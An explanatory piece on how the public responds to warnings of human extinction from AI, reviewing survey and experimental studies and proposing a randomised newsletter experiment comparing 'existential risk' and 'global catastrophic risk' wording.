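At least one respondent seems to have misread the statement. They wrote that AI "does not need to be extinct" as long as it is regulated, apparently taking "extinction from AI" to mean the extinction of AI. Rethink Priorities lists the answer among those about human control. One answer isn't enough to tell how common the mistake is, but it shows that people can misunderstand even a plain word like "extinction" in a short sentence.

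Hardly any of the published answers describe the subject as too upsetting to think about. The closest are a few complaints about "doom and gloom" and a fearful approach to AI. This is only weak evidence against the idea that people avoid thoughts of death, because people who do so may not realise it. Someone who feels uneasy about extinction may look for a reasonable objection, settle on climate change being more urgent, and sincerely believe that was their reason all along. Psychologists call this post hoc rationalisation, and Rethink Priorities warns that it could affect any of the answers. People may also have several reasons for disagreeing, in which case they would still disagree after someone answered the one they wrote down.

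The most common reason for disagreeing, given by about 123 people (11 percent of the whole sample), was that other priorities mattered more. Researchers could test this reason with a statement that calls for action on AI without comparing it with other dangers. If the comparison put these people off, disagreement could fall from 31 percent to about 20 percent. If disagreement barely changed, the comparison was probably not what put most of them off.

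Age may matter too. Among those who disagreed, 43.3 percent of the younger half mentioned other priorities, compared with 27.8 percent of the older half. Rethink Priorities had not planned this analysis and treats the result as something to confirm in a larger survey. The survey could not capture people who turn away completely, because all participants were paid to read the statement and respond.

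### Whether warnings crowd out other worries

Some critics fear that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does, such as spreading misinformation or reproducing social biases. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

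Each group of participants read five news headlines with short introductions about either the existential risks of AI, its immediate risks or its benefits, except for a control group, which read none. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter.

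The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's ratings compared with the control group. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with so many tests a few differences will look significant by chance. The last column shows whether each result remained significant after a correction for this.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Significant after correction |
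|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
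| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly missed |
| Impact of immediate harm | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

Only the fall of 0.42 in May looks like distraction here, and it did not recur in the larger June experiment. The June figures are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, which rules out a drop as large as May's, at least among the Americans who took part. The difference could come from the British half of the May sample or from the questions, since people rated one statement about each kind of risk in May but every statement in June.

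People who read no headlines already thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so. They thought the two kinds of harm would matter about equally if they happened. Similarly, many of the people who rejected the CAIS statement told Rethink Priorities that they thought extinction was unlikely or far off.

The rise in existential ratings is also some evidence against the idea that people dismiss warnings about extinction defensively. If most participants had done so, their ratings should have stayed the same or fallen. But the rise was only about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, and on a ten-point version of the question in June it was not statistically significant after the correction. A minority could also have become more sceptical even though the average rose.

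A higher rating also doesn't necessarily mean greater interest, since a person could decide that AI is capable of terrible things and never want to read about it again. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to support and sign a petition for responsible AI development, which would be closer to engagement, but they don't report the results in the main article.

The critics also worry about effects on institutions, not just on individual opinion. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments do not show whether talk of existential risk affects research funding or regulators' attention. A government could neglect biased software because its advisers were focused on extinction, even if every voter still worried about bias.

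### An audience that chose to listen

Trippenbach and colleagues single out "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" as the sort of message most people are likely to dismiss. The phrase is almost exactly the title of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that building superhuman AI would kill everyone. In March 2026, Soares presented the book's argument at a public event at Harvard, and the audience answered the same questions before and after.

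*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of an audience before and after a talk by Soares. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed both surveys with answers the researchers could match.

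Respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The median answer moved from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range, which Kestin and Soares summarise as a rise from 50 to 70 percent. That makes the change sound larger than it was for most people, since 61 percent chose the same range both times and the average rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

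The largest changes were among people who knew little about the subject beforehand. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing about it.

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Same estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
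| Expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

The fall among self-described experts comes from two people, so it could easily be chance. Agreement with the CAIS statement also rose after the event, from 93 to 96 percent, and strong agreement rose from 73 to 85 percent.

These results show that a blunt warning of extinction does not always make people defensive. But everyone in the audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with "everyone dies" in its title. When researchers put the CAIS statement to 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024, only about 40 percent agreed. Two years of progress in AI may explain some of the gap, but people who had no interest in extinction, or strongly wanted to avoid the subject, probably did not attend the talk.

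Some of the people who came may also have turned away during the evening. Of the 129 who took the first survey, 40 have no matching second survey. They may have left early because the subject upset or bored them, or they may have wanted to get home. Their second answers could have made the average change smaller or larger.

The study had no comparison group. Asking another group the same questions before and after a talk on a different subject would have shown how much answers change simply because people answer twice. People who have just heard an argument may also feel that they ought to agree with it, even in an anonymous poll. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this pressure and the self-selection. Soares was both the speaker and one of the two researchers.

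A much shorter explanation may also raise concern. In a pilot study by Wilson, 52 percent of participants became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI after reading a three-minute article on superintelligence. Like the Harvard audience, however, they had agreed to pay attention before they encountered the argument, so neither result shows how many people would have opened the article or come to the talk.

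### An experiment that would separate the causes

Researchers could answer that by inviting people to sign up for a real newsletter and varying how they describe it. Half the invitations would call its subject "existential risk", and half would call it "global catastrophic risk". Within each half, people would get one of three descriptions, again chosen at random:

- no explanation;
- a list of threats, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and dangerous AI;
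- the same list, with a statement that these threats could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future.

The list of threats is useful because an ordinary definition of existential risk also mentions extinction. If such a definition left sign-ups unchanged, it might have attracted some people by correcting a misreading and put off just as many others by mentioning extinction. A study could measure both effects by listing the threats first and adding extinction separately.

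Here are invented sign-up rates for three possible causes, in pairs with "existential risk" first and "global catastrophic risk" second.

| Main cause of reluctance | No explanation | Threats listed | Extinction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading the term | 4% and 8% | 8% and 8% | 8% and 8% |
| Disliking the term | 4% and 8% | 4% and 8% | 4% and 8% |
| Disliking the idea of extinction | 5% and 8% | 5% and 8% | 4% and 4% |

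If people misread "existential risk", the gap in sign-ups between the two names should close once they know what the newsletter covers. If they understand the term but dislike how it sounds, the gap should remain. If they dislike the idea of extinction, mentioning extinction should reduce sign-ups under either name. "Existential risk" might then do slightly worse even before extinction is mentioned, because the term already makes some people think of it. Real results would probably mix all three patterns.

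The researchers would also ask people to say in their own words what they thought the newsletter was about, to check whether the list of threats had corrected any misreadings. Asking before the invitation could make people think harder than usual about the term, but if the question came afterwards, some people would already have learned the answer by clicking. Asking half the participants before and half after would avoid relying on either order.

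Comparing people who misread the term with people who understood it could not alone show how misreading affected sign-ups. Those who understood it may already have been more interested in the subject, and more likely to sign up whatever the newsletter was called. Comparing sign-ups between the randomly assigned invitations avoids this problem.

The invitation should be easy to ignore. People who must read a text to get paid cannot turn away from it, and most of the evidence on AI has this limitation. The researchers could place the invitation at the end of an unrelated survey, make clear that people can skip it without penalty, and record who opens a link, who signs up and who is still reading a month later.

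Such a study would have to be large, because few people sign up. If the name "existential risk" cut sign-ups from 8 to 4 percent and the list of threats removed the difference, researchers would need about 1,300 people in each of the six groups for an 80 percent chance of detecting the list's effect on that difference. If the name cut sign-ups only to 6 percent, they would need about 5,400 in each group, or more than 32,000 in total.

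LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes a larger randomised experiment, run with the campaign group Extinction Rebellion UK, that reached more than 350,000 Facebook users in Birmingham, Oxford and Cardiff. The researchers varied the pictures in advertisements for local climate events and compared an urgent call to take part with a polite invitation. Advertisements for the newsletter could test the two names in the same way, among people who are free to scroll past. The survey would still be needed to find out what those people thought the names meant.
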